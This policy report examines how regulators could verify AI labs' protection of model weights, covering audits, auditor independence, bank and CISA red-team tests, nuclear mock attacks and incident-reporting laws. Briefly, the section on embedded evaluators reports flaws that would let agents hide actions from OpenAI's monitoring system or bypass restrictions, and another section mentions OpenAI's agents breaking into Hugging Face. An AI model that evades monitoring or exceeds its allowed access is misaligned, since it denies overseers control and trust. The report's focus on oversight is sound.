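The EU's Code of Practice calls for developers to define a security goal, including which attackers their protections should stop. These must include insiders and non-state outside attackers. The Code's outside security reviews can therefore test whether the protections would stop those attackers, not only whether the company followed its procedures. But developers have considerable freedom in setting the goal.

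#### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would address the weakness of letting developers write their own standard. It would require large frontier developers to publish a framework and undergo annual audits of their compliance with it, according to BillTrack50. The largest would also face continuing assessments by federally licensed independent verification organizations. These verifiers would judge whether a framework, if followed properly, is adequate to reduce catastrophic risk, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill. The Department of Commerce would set the licensing criteria.

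A verifier with the power to reject weak security promises could turn down a lab's promise to protect its model weights only from amateur attackers. How strict verifiers would be in practice depends on the licensing criteria. A verifier may also fear losing business to a more lenient competitor.

Sponsors introduced HB9925 on 23 July 2026, and it went to two House committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). HB9925 will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027.

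Democrats will control both houses of the next Congress, but Lau, Frame and colleagues wrote on 1 December 2026 that the direction of AI policy was still unclear (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Crowell & Moring finds support in both parties for rules on frontier models but expects divided government to make their scope and timing uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

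Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate commerce committee in the outgoing Congress, has proposed an alternative. NIST would write the safety standards, and independent auditors would check compliance before a developer released a model, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Audits against a government standard would be easier to compare across companies than audits against each company's own framework. But an audit required before release could come too late to protect the model's weights, because a thief can copy them as soon as the developer has trained the model.

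#### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is not legally enforceable, so a signatory could hire an auditor to examine very little without breaking any law. Its main value for security may be that the companies have publicly accepted outside audits in principle, which makes it harder for them to argue that audits are impossible.

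### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI lab with nearly the same access as an employee. Embedded evaluators could find more than conventional auditors because they can follow up on surprises instead of waiting for the company to answer written questions.

OpenAI tried a version of third-party auditing between 21 July and 11 August 2026. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risks, each sent one researcher. The researchers could examine internal code and documentation and question some of the technical staff, according to a Reuters report published by CNA. OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, and they worked on company devices that never left the building, which gave them less freedom than most employees have.

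METR and Redwood tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents for misbehavior. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitoring system. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's Codex coding agents to bypass security restrictions. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every vulnerability affecting the safeguards it had in use, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

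The pilot is good evidence that outsiders can find serious problems quickly when a company gives them access, but much weaker evidence about weight security as a whole. Weak monitoring could help a misbehaving agent steal weights, but the researchers didn't test whether a criminal group or foreign spies could break in. They also examined the system as of 21 July or earlier, and OpenAI was expanding it while they worked.

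The pilot also doesn't fit neatly into the AAL scale, because the researchers had some of the internal access that Brundage and colleagues expect at AAL-2 but stayed for three weeks rather than several months. METR's *Updates* (2026) lists a similar exercise at Anthropic in March, in which one METR employee spent three weeks testing some of the company's monitoring and security systems and also found new vulnerabilities.

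METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to give independent evaluators access similar to employees', according to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*. This access would be more useful to a regulator if evaluators could also return to check repairs, because a verified fix is direct evidence of security effort, while the company's own assurance is another security claim.

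### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor that depends on a developer for income has a reason to avoid upsetting the developer. Illinois and California both allow a developer to pay its auditor if the payment does not depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a favorable report, but the developer can still hire a different auditor the next year.

An auditor may also depend on other business with the developer. Accenture, a large consulting firm, formed a business group with Anthropic in December 2025 and planned to train about 30,000 of its staff to use Claude. If a firm with such a partnership audited Anthropic, a harsh report could endanger much more income than the audit fee.

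Illinois forbids an audit if either party has a financial interest in the other, but it is unclear whether a commercial partnership would count. California's AB 1405 is broader and rules out any financial, business or employment relationship that could reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's independence or objectivity.

Some evaluators charge no fees. METR took no payment from OpenAI for its August 2026 investigation of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. Earlier that month, METR reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months. That funding makes it less dependent on a developer's goodwill than a small consultancy would be.

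But METR still depends on developers for access. METR (2026) disclosed that it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model under a nondisclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. A developer that disliked an evaluator's findings could offer less access the next time. A legal right of access would reduce this pressure. Illinois gives auditors a right to all materials reasonably necessary for their work, but the developer still chooses the auditor.

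### The Gujarat experiment

The best experimental evidence on auditor independence comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the private auditors who measured their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 plants that tested whether a different arrangement would produce more honest reports.

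About half the plants kept the existing system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. The researchers also sent other inspectors, unannounced, to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, auditors' pay depended partly on how accurate their reports were.

Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, a form of air pollution, when the true figure was 59 percent. Many of the reported readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average.

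The original audits fail the informativeness test almost completely. Since 59 percent of plants broke the limit, a regulator who had read no reports should have given any plant a 41 percent chance of complying. Auditors gave 93 percent of plants a clean result. Even if those included every compliant plant, only 44 percent of clean reports (41 divided by 93) would have been correct, so a clean report could raise the regulator's confidence in a plant by at most three percentage points.

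The Gujarat experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from central payment alone. The repeated measurements may have mattered as much, because auditors knew they might be caught lying. Pollution is also easier to check than security. A second inspector can measure the same chimney's emissions, but a second security team may reasonably disagree with the first about whether a network is well defended. Large auditing firms might also have more reputation to lose than the auditors in the experiment did.

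Despite these differences, a regulator could adapt the method to AI. It could keep a list of qualified auditors, assign them at random and have another team repeat some of their tests. The repeat tests should cover matters that competent people will agree on, such as whether former employees can still log in.

Illinois plans to charge large developers a share of the cost of administering its law, and a similar fee could fund the audits. The legislature would have to change the law first, because each developer currently hires its own auditor. Assigning auditors at random would also be difficult while few firms can do the work, because if only two were qualified, both would soon know every developer well.

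Brundage and colleagues recommend several of these safeguards, including waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. They also propose an oversight body modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of American public companies. Such a body could discover that an auditor was too lenient without relying on complaints from developers, who rarely have a reason to object to leniency.

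### Objections about cost and trade secrets

Some in the industry object to the burden of audits. Critics of an earlier version of the federal legislation attacked its "aggressive auditing regime and data-sharing requirements", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The direct cost is modest for the companies involved. An AAL-2 audit at $1 million would cost the smallest company covered by the Illinois law 0.2 percent of its revenue, and a more demanding audit at $5 million a year would cost it 1 percent.

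The cost would matter much more to a startup, so most of these schemes exempt smaller companies. Representative Scott Franklin defended the FRONTIER Act partly on this ground, saying in a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office that it focused on "the handful of companies" developing the most powerful models.

The demand on skilled staff is harder to dismiss. The engineers who can explain how a developer protects its weights are scarce, and several regulators might ask them similar questions in the same year. Illinois and California have tried to limit this duplication. California's agency must, where practicable, accept audits prepared for similar requirements. Illinois will let developers comply through federal rules it judges equivalent, including rules on independent audits. This saves effort, but Illinois needs to make sure the substitute is not weaker on weight security, because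 the law's test for an equivalent audit mentions assessing catastrophic risks and reporting incidents but not protecting weights.

Developers also fear that embedded evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals, according to the Reuters report on the OpenAI pilot. The concern is reasonable because the same few evaluators work with several competing developers and cannot deliberately forget a useful idea. Brundage and colleagues suggest adopting the "clean teams" used in company mergers, which see confidential information but take no part in decisions that might exploit it.

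Attackers also target auditors. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using publicly available models, and in the other, attackers systematically probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information either time, but a more successful attack on an auditor could expose the weaknesses of every developer the auditor had examined.

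Illinois allows developers to protect their secrets by making auditors work on the premises and restricting their notes and copies. OpenAI imposed similar conditions in its pilot. Audits can still take place under these conditions, so secrecy is a better reason to control how auditors work than to keep them out. But the restrictions can make an audit worse. An auditor who can't keep notes may struggle to defend a critical finding if the developer disputes it.

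## Penetration tests and red teams

Auditors can confirm that a developer's controls exist and that staff follow them, but they usually can't tell whether the controls would stop an intruder. The most direct way to find out is to hire skilled people to try to get in. Large banks in Britain and the EU already undergo such tests under their regulators' supervision. AI developers have said much less about outside tests of their defenses.

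### Types of test

A developer that says outsiders tested its security could mean anything from an automated scan to a secret attack lasting months.

| Test | What the testers do | What it can add to an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability scan | Run software that looks for known flaws, such as missing updates | A check of every machine in range instead of a sample |
| Penetration test | Try to break into defined systems | Whether several minor flaws together let an intruder in |
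| Red-team exercise | Imitate an attacker against the whole organization, usually without telling its defenders | Whether staff notice an intruder and respond |
| Threat-led test | Run a red-team exercise based on intelligence about the organization's likely attackers | Whether the defenses work against the methods those attackers use |

Auditors struggle to judge how carefully analysts examine suspicious traffic, but a red team can measure this by attacking without warning the analysts. Such an exercise might have shown Target that its staff weren't acting on alarms. Good results are also hard to fake, because a company can't prepare for an attack by writing a policy the week before.

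Audits still offer broader coverage. Testers may stop looking once they reach their target, so a report that describes one way in may miss others.

### A regulator-run test, step by step

Britain's financial regulators have run threat-led tests since 2014 under a program called CBEST, according to the Bank of England's *2024 CBEST thematic* (2024). The euro area's central banks developed a similar method, TIBER-EU. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) now requires the most important financial firms to undergo a threat-led test at least every three years, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Cybersecurity ECB issues TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide* (2025). The European Commission set out the detailed rules in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025).

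A test begins when the authority notifies a firm that it must run one. The firm appoints a small "control team" to manage the test with officials from the authority. Senior management knows about it, but the staff who defend the network, known as the blue team, do not. Where possible, everyone involved refers to the test only by a code name.

The firm has six months from the notification to propose which of its critical functions the testers will attack, and the authority must approve the choice. The firm also selects the testers, but the authority can reject them. An outside team needs a manager with at least five years' experience and two more members with at least two years each.

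A separate intelligence provider then typically spends about four weeks studying who might attack the firm and what they could learn about it. It proposes scenarios based on different attackers, and the head of the control team picks at least three. At most one may involve a threat that nobody has yet observed.

The attack lasts at least 12 weeks on the firm's live systems. The testers try to reach agreed targets, called flags, and report progress every week. If they get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, so that they can test the defenses further inside. If an employee notices the intrusion, the control team looks for a way to continue without revealing the test.

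Afterwards the control team tells the defenders what happened. The testers write a report within four weeks, and the defenders write their own. Within ten weeks of the attack's end, the two sides replay it together, comparing the testers' actions with the defenders' responses. They can also try attacks that the testers had no chance to attempt.

The firm then sends the authority a summary and a repair plan. For each weakness, the plan must give the root cause, the proposed repair, the expected completion date and the staff responsible. The authority issues an attestation confirming that the firm carried out the test properly, but not that its security is good.

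The authority's test managers receive detailed reports from both sides and can ask the firm to leave out information that would help an attacker. The rules don't require publication. British regulators shared CBEST results only with participating firms until 2023, according to Linklaters' *Cyber focus UK regulators publish 2023 CBEST findings* (2023), and now publish combined findings without naming firms.

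### What the tests have found

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* (2025) covers 13 assessments in which testers used 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per assessment. This average is hard to interpret because a single attack involves many small steps. The report doesn't give the number of firms that kept testers away from their most important systems.

Most of the weaknesses were basic. Testers found systems missing updates, weak or badly stored passwords, poorly tuned monitoring and too few barriers between parts of the network. Staff fell for deceptive messages, and some help desks did little to check who was calling. The regulators said their findings "continue to highlight gaps" in basic defenses, according to American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics*. More than a decade of testing has not eliminated simple mistakes at large financial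 firms, but these results can't show whether the firms' security would have been worse without the tests.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has published fuller accounts of individual tests. In 2022 its red team attacked a large infrastructure organization that CISA (2023) described as having a mature security posture. The team gained lasting access and moved between several sites. An extra login check kept the team out of one sensitive business system, and the team ran out of time before completing its plan to reach another.

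In 2023, CISA ran an unannounced red team exercise against a US federal agency. The exercise lasted about eight months, and the team spent the last three working with the defenders. According to CISA (2024), the agency never detected the team during the first phase. A fault in the team's software once sent 8 gigabytes of data through the network in an afternoon, and the agency's tools did not flag it as unusual.

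This matters for AI because the large size of model weights is supposed to make theft easier to notice. At 8 gigabytes a day, a thief would need 125 days to remove one terabyte, which is less time than CISA's team spent undetected. Daily transfers might have attracted more attention than a single one, but the size of the weights makes theft easier to notice only if the developer's monitoring works.

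CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (November 2024) describes a three-month test at another infrastructure organization. The team reached several sensitive systems but not the network that controlled physical equipment. Defenders removed much of the team's access over several weeks, but only after CISA formally told them about the weakness it had used to get in. The organization's security staff had already reported that weakness, but its leaders had made fixing it a low priority. For a regulator, that decision is unusually direct evidence of low effort.

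CISA chose these cases for their lessons, so they don't show how often well-defended organizations keep testers out.

### What a failed attack shows

Suppose a regulator thinks an AI lab is equally likely to have strong or weak security. The regulator sends in a skilled team that breaks into 80 percent of weak labs and 20 percent of strong ones. Out of 100 weak labs and 100 strong ones, the team would fail at 20 weak labs and 80 strong ones, so a failure at this lab raises the chance that its security is strong from 50 to 80 percent.

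A less skilled team might break into only 30 percent of weak labs and 5 percent of strong ones. It would fail at 70 weak labs and 95 strong ones, so its failure raises the chance that the lab is strong to only 95 ÷ 165, or about 58 percent. The general formula, when both kinds of lab are equally likely at the start, is:

chance the lab is strong = chance of failure at a strong lab ÷ (chance of failure at a strong lab + chance of failure at a weak lab)

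| Testers | Chance the lab is strong if they fail | Chance the lab is strong if they get in |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled team | 80% | 20% |
| Less skilled team | 58% | 14% |
| Equally likely to be either | 66% | 19% |

Passing a penetration test is weak evidence of good security unless the regulator knows how skilled the testers were. A successful break-in is informative whatever the testers' skill, though it is slightly stronger evidence of poor security when they are less skilled.

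Developers also have a reason to hire weak testers. In this example, a weak lab passes 20 percent of the time against the skilled team and 70 percent against the less skilled one. The EU's minimum experience requirements and the authority's veto address this problem, but years of experience are only a rough guide to skill. A team's record of breaking into comparable organizations is a better one. CISA says it is not unusual for its team to gain access to the central directory that manages an organization's accounts, so a failure by that team would be some evidence that the organization's security is good.

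Repeating the test helps if the attempts are independent. Two failures by equally skilled teams would raise the chance that the lab is strong to 94 percent. But a team that returns with the same methods will probably fail for the same reasons. The Bank of England strongly encourages firms to change testers between assessments and says regulators will ask questions when they don't.

If commercial testers fail to break into a developer's systems, that is much better evidence that the developer could stop a criminal group than that it could stop a state. Commercial testers work within legal limits and for a few months, while an intelligence service can break the law and wait for years. ITPro's *Bank of England unveils cyber security framework* reports that when CBEST, the Bank's testing framework, began, an official said its results should provide a "direct readout" of a firm's ability to withstand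 attack. This is too optimistic for attacks by states. Tests by government teams would be better evidence if those teams can imitate states more closely.

### Objections and replies

A company can make a test easy by excluding its weakest systems. Requiring a regulator to approve the scope reduces this problem, but some attack routes run through other companies' networks. In the 2023 test, CISA moved from the federal agency into an outside partner's network. It says ordinary assessments and audits rarely test such routes, partly because of network ownership and legal agreements. An AI developer that keeps its weights in a cloud company's data center would need that company to take part in testing these routes. DORA lets suppliers' staff join the control team and provides for joint tests of firms that share a supplier.

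Advance notice can also distort the results. Defenders who expect an attack will be more alert, which is why the European Commission wants tests to be secret. But the firm's managers still know about the test months ahead. If they use that time to make lasting repairs, the regulator has already achieved part of its aim. Temporary measures, such as extra staff on night shifts, would be more misleading, but they are hard to arrange without making the defenders suspicious. CISA can avoid the problem at federal agencies, which it may test without notice or permission.

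Test results also go out of date, and DORA's three-year interval is very long for an AI developer. Brundage and colleagues recommend extra reviews after major changes, such as a new release or a serious incident. Even infrequent tests can still find long-lasting weaknesses, such as the two powerful accounts at the federal agency whose passwords nobody had changed in more than eight years.

Test attacks on live systems can crash them or destroy data. The EU rules let the head of the control team suspend a test, and they require testers to remove their tools and securely delete any passwords they obtained. Careless testing can also create new weaknesses. In the infrastructure test CISA described in 2024, its team got in through something an earlier outside security assessment had left behind. At an AI lab, testers who reached the weights would become a theft risk. They could instead aim for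 a harmless file stored beside the weights, then send out dummy data as large as the weights to see whether anyone noticed.

Testers also take legal risks, because breaking into a computer without permission is usually a crime. A developer can authorize attacks on its own systems but not on those of its suppliers, and a tester may attack a supplier's system by mistake. The EU rules require outside testers to carry insurance against negligence and misconduct. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for researchers and auditors who act in good faith and follow established practices. Without these conditions, the protection would leave nobody responsible for the damage a reckless tester caused.

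### What AI developers report

AI companies often use "red teaming" to mean trying to make a model produce harmful output. Anthropic reported large-scale human red-teaming of the classifiers that block dangerous requests to its models. OpenAI planned to hire red-teaming organizations to help prevent criminal use of its models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use*. These tests show little about how well a developer protects its model weights. A stolen model runs without the classifiers, so a developer could do very well on these tests and still have weights that are easy to steal. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* also separates measures against misuse from controls against theft.

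Developers have said less about attacks on their own networks. Anthropic's October 2024 security standard called for periodic, broadly scoped and independent testing by expert red-teamers. This requirement sets out the company's expectations and doesn't report any test results. It also doesn't specify which attackers the testers should imitate, and since May 2025 the standard has excluded sophisticated insiders.

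OpenAI said in March 2025 that it had hired SpecterOps, an American security company, to run simulated attacks on its corporate, cloud and production systems. Those systems could well include those that hold its model weights, but OpenAI gave no results in the announcement.

In June 2026 SpecterOps (2026) announced that it would also work with OpenAI to bring AI tools to SpecterOps's customers through OpenAI's Daybreak partner program. SpecterOps therefore has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with the company it tests. This may matter little when OpenAI uses the findings privately to fix its defenses, since OpenAI gains nothing from flattering results, but it would matter more if a regulator relied on the findings.

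Developers could publish more about their security tests without describing their weaknesses. The risk reports that Anthropic introduced in 2026 already leave out sensitive details. A similar summary of a test could state who carried it out, how long it lasted, whether the defenders knew about it, how much help the testers received and whether they reached the model weights. It could also list how many of the 31 attack routes in RAND's SL3 study the testers tried, to show how broad the test was.

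## Mock attacks on nuclear plants as a precedent

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tests the guards at nuclear power plants by staging mock armed attacks. It has run these "force-on-force" inspections since 1991 and now inspects each plant once every three years. The program is a useful precedent for AI because the regulator, rather than the company, decides which attacker the defenses must stop. It is also a warning, because the NRC decided in April 2026 to let the plants run the attacks themselves after 2028.

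### The attacker a plant must defeat

Each plant must be able to defend itself against a "design basis threat", which the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* for 2025 defines as a set of attacker characteristics, equipment, methods and tactics. The NRC bases the threat on how terrorist groups operate and keeps the details secret. In 2007 it began to assume that attackers could split into several teams and enter at several points, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*.

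Nuclear power plants must guard against sabotage that could release radiation. Two factories that handle highly enriched uranium must also be able to stop thieves from taking it, which is closer to the problem AI developers face.

The threat that plants must defend against focuses on non-state actors, according to the NRC's proposed rule *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026). A plant could therefore pass every inspection without showing that it could hold off a foreign army.

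### How an inspection works

NRC inspectors first spend a week at the plant planning the attack. They tour the site, study how the guards intend to defend it and talk through attacks using a model of the plant. Active-duty members of US Special Operations Command help them write scenarios to test possible weaknesses. Each scenario has a "target set", the smallest combination of equipment or operator actions whose loss would probably damage the reactor core or expose the spent fuel.

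The inspectors return two weeks later. In the meantime, the attackers rehearse, and the plant can object that a scenario is unrealistic or goes beyond the design basis threat. An NRC blog post (2013) called the scenario a "closely guarded secret" known only to the attackers and the inspection team. But according to a 2026 NRC staff paper, the plant receives the attackers' detailed plan so it can prepare the exercise. The paper doesn't explain how the plant keeps the plan from its guards. Even guards who know nothing of the plan probably expect an attack, because the plant has to bring in a second guard force for the exercise.

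During a mock attack, one guard force continues to protect the plant while another fights the attackers, according to the NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Force-on-Force Security Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants*. Both sides fire blanks and use laser equipment to simulate shots. The attackers try to reach everything in the target set and pretend to destroy it.

| Result | What happened |
|---|---|
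| Effective | The guards protected the target set |
| Marginal | The attackers destroyed part of the target set but not all of it |
| Ineffective | The attackers destroyed the whole target set |
| Indeterminate | Something, such as a mistake by the people running the exercise, made the result unreliable |

### Results and penalties

In 2025 the NRC ran 33 exercises in 18 inspections. The guards' defense was effective in 30 exercises, marginal in one and ineffective in two. From 2018 to 2025 the defense was ineffective in eight exercises, with no more than two in any year.

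All eight led to "green" findings, the NRC's lowest category, which means very low security significance. A plant with a green finding must correct the problem but faces no further action. The NRC can respond to more serious findings with extra inspections or, in the worst case, an order to shut down. Putting the loss of a whole target set in the lowest category is strange and gives plants little reason to fear failing. The public report doesn't name the plants that failed, so they also avoid most of the embarrassment.

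The high pass rate is hard to interpret. Plants may pass because the inspections have pushed them to train their guards well, as the NRC intends, or because they know roughly when the attack will come and what the attackers can do. Every plant takes the test, so there is no untested group to compare them with.

There is better evidence that the exercises find problems other inspections miss. NRC staff wrote in the 2026 paper that exercises still reveal weaknesses that are not readily visible in a plant's security plans, even at sites the agency has inspected several times. For example, after watching the guards move, inspectors advised plants on how to keep guards from shooting one another. According to the Congressional Research Service, 11 of 23 force-on-force inspections in 2012 found performance deficiencies. This figure isn't comparable with the count of ineffective exercises, because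 a deficiency can be much less serious than losing a target set.

### Who plays the attackers

US law requires the NRC to "mitigate any potential conflict of interest" that could influence an exercise. Yet the nuclear industry manages the attackers. The Nuclear Energy Institute, its trade association, runs one of the two attack teams, and the plant owners Entergy and NextEra run the other. In 2019 the NRC also agreed to let plants set up more teams, subject to its approval.

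The same trade association lobbies for the plants, so mock attackers who work for the industry have a reason not to embarrass it. In July 2025 the association asked the NRC to stop leading exercises at power plants.

The NRC has relied on three safeguards against this. Its inspectors and the special operations advisers supervise the attack team, the government supplies standardized laser equipment, and the NRC writes the scenarios. Attackers who must follow someone else's plan have fewer chances to go easy on the plant, but they could still move slowly or ignore an opening, which an experienced adviser might notice.

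### How the program grew and shrank

Before September 2001, the NRC inspected each site only about once every eight years. It suspended the exercises after the 11 September attacks, when guards were already on their highest alert, and resumed them in February 2003. The full program restarted in November 2004 with a more capable imaginary attacker. Congress made the three-year cycle law in 2005.

The NRC later cut the exercises it led at each inspection from three to two, and in January 2026 to one. By then President Trump had ordered it to revise its security rules to "reduce unnecessary burdens". In the NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), staff proposed to stop treating the loss of a target set as a violation in itself and to drop the labels "effective" and "ineffective". Plants could write the detailed scenarios, while the NRC would choose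 the targets and approve the result. Staff also planned to adopt a scoring system, which the industry was developing, to limit how many of the attackers' assumed abilities an exercise could use.

In April, the commissioners approved the new treatment of results and the larger role for plants, according to the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026). They also went further than their staff had proposed by deciding that the NRC will stop running mock attacks after the current three-year cycle ends in 2028. It will instead observe a single exercise that each plant conducts itself.

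Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, defended the changes in Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). He said that plants "know their facilities better than we do", so their help would make the attacks more realistic. He also expected both sides to learn more if they stopped thinking about who won. Similarly, the industry told NRC staff that the new approach would put improvement ahead of "pass/fail" results. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Access Control* says that nuclear plants face the highest security standards of any American industry and exceed them.

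Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, called the future exercises "a stage-managed event" and compared them to professional wrestling. In the group's *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), he argued that the exercises would create conflicts of interest that violate the NRC's legal mandate.

Groom is right that a plant's staff know its weaknesses best, but they also have the strongest reason to keep those weaknesses out of the scenario. Until 2028 the NRC can limit this by choosing the target and approving the plan. After that, Lyman's concern is much harder to answer. According to NRC staff, the agency uses none of its three safeguards when it observes the exercises that plants already run for themselves. The NRC has until June 2028 to explain how the new system will work, and it could add safeguards by then. Lyman's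 legal argument is less certain, because the law lets the NRC decide how much protection against conflicts is "necessary and appropriate".

Dropping the labels would also deprive the public of its only regular count of how often the mock attackers win, a drawback Groom did not address. That count comes from the annual report to Congress, which NRC staff acknowledged would have to change because there would be no formal results to report.

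The rule the NRC proposed in June 2026 would replace many detailed security requirements with broader performance goals. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) argued that this would let owners "dramatically weaken" their defenses. Performance goals can work well, since a plant may find a better way to stop attackers than the rules prescribe. But they make independent tests more important, because measuring a fence doesn't show whether guards would stop an attack.

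### What carries over to AI

The most useful feature to copy is that the NRC defines the threat, so a plant owner can't choose which attackers its security claim covers. An AI developer currently can, as Anthropic did when it excluded sophisticated insiders. A regulator could turn one of RAND's five classes of attacker into a design basis threat for AI labs. The regulator might specify ten skilled intruders with six months to work, the help of one bribed employee and a software flaw unknown to the lab. The lab could simulate the flaw by letting the testers in at the relevant point, much as the attackers at a nuclear plant use lasers instead of bullets. The testers then wouldn't need to find a real flaw.

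The precedent is less helpful for attacks by states, because the NRC's threat focuses on non-state actors.

Nuclear plants also need a license to operate, while AI labs usually don't. A plant that refused a mock attack could lose its license. But a law could require AI labs to accept mock attacks without requiring them to be licensed, and the threat of closure may matter less than it seems, given that all eight recent failures ended in green findings. The NRC also has resident inspectors who watch the plants' daily security operations. They resemble the embedded evaluators that OpenAI and Anthropic have tried, but the inspectors work for the regulator and don't need the company's invitation.

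The analogy is weaker when it comes to what the attackers must reach. To succeed at a plant, they have to destroy everything in a target set, so backup equipment helps the defenders. A thief at an AI lab needs only one complete copy of the weights, so every extra copy helps the thief. Suppose attackers have a 20 percent chance of reaching each of three items, and the chances are independent:

- At a plant where all three items form the target set, the attackers succeed 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8 percent of the time.
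- At a lab where each item is a copy of the weights, they succeed 1 − (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) = 49 percent of the time.

The real chances wouldn't be independent, because a password that opens one server may open another. That would narrow the gap but not reverse it. A test at an AI lab should therefore let the attackers go after any copy they can find, instead of a single target the regulator picked in advance.

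Theft of weights is also harder to notice than sabotage or the theft of uranium. A uranium factory can check whether material is missing, but a lab still has its weights after someone copies them. This is a reason to use mock attacks more at AI labs, because the testers know whether they succeeded even if the lab noticed nothing.

An armed assault is over quickly, so the NRC can test a plant's response in a few days. Before the recent changes, its inspectors nominally spent 393 hours on each force-on-force inspection, about ten working weeks for one person. A realistic test of an AI lab would need to last longer, because an intruder in a computer network can wait for months. A three-year cycle, like that of the EU's bank tests, would also be too slow for AI labs.

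A mock armed attack also reveals little about defenses against remote intruders. The NRC reviews plants' computer security in separate inspections, which produced 41 of the 61 security findings at power plants in 2025. The agency expects that number to fall as the plants' programs mature. The count shows that a plant can have good guards and still have many faults in its computer security, though it doesn't measure how dangerous those faults were. The threat-led tests of banks are a better model for testing an AI lab's network.

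The nuclear program is more useful as a model for the law that requires such tests. Congress set how often the NRC must test each plant but let the agency decide how independent the attackers should be, and the agency is now reducing that independence. A law for AI labs could require the regulator to write the scenarios, appoint the attackers and publish how many labs the attackers broke into.

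## Breach reporting and the intrusions it misses

Audits and staged attacks can only estimate how a developer would fare against a real attacker, whereas authorities can learn about actual intrusions from breach reports. Several laws require AI developers to report serious incidents, or soon will. But the US state laws don't require them to report a theft of model weights until somebody is hurt, and developers can't report thefts they haven't noticed.

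### Who must report, and how fast

| Duty | Who must report | Deadline | Status in late 2026 | Covers a theft that injures nobody? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days from discovery | In force | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident occurred | In force from 1 January 2027 | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | In force from 1 January 2027 | No |
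| EU Code of Practice | Companies that sign it | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | In operation | Yes |
| SEC Form 8-K | Companies listed in the US | Four business days after judging the incident material | In force | Only if it matters to investors |
| CIRCIA | Most larger companies in 16 sectors, under the proposed rule | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | Final rule under White House review | Probably |

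The three state laws share a template, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. When an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three shorten the deadline to 24 hours and require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

In New York and Illinois, the reporting period begins when a developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so the developer can't gain time by putting off a formal conclusion. In California, it begins when the developer "discovers" the incident, which leaves more room for argument.

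The EU Code's reporting deadlines depend on the type of harm. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights.

Companies listed in the US must disclose material breaches in Form 8-K, a public filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). This applies to an AI developer only if it or its parent is listed, as Google's parent Alphabet is. The company itself decides whether a breach is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. A large company might decide that the secret theft of one model isn't material if no customers left.

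The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) would be much broader, but it has no force until CISA issues a final rule. CISA sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and it was still under review on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). The rule is expected to take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026).

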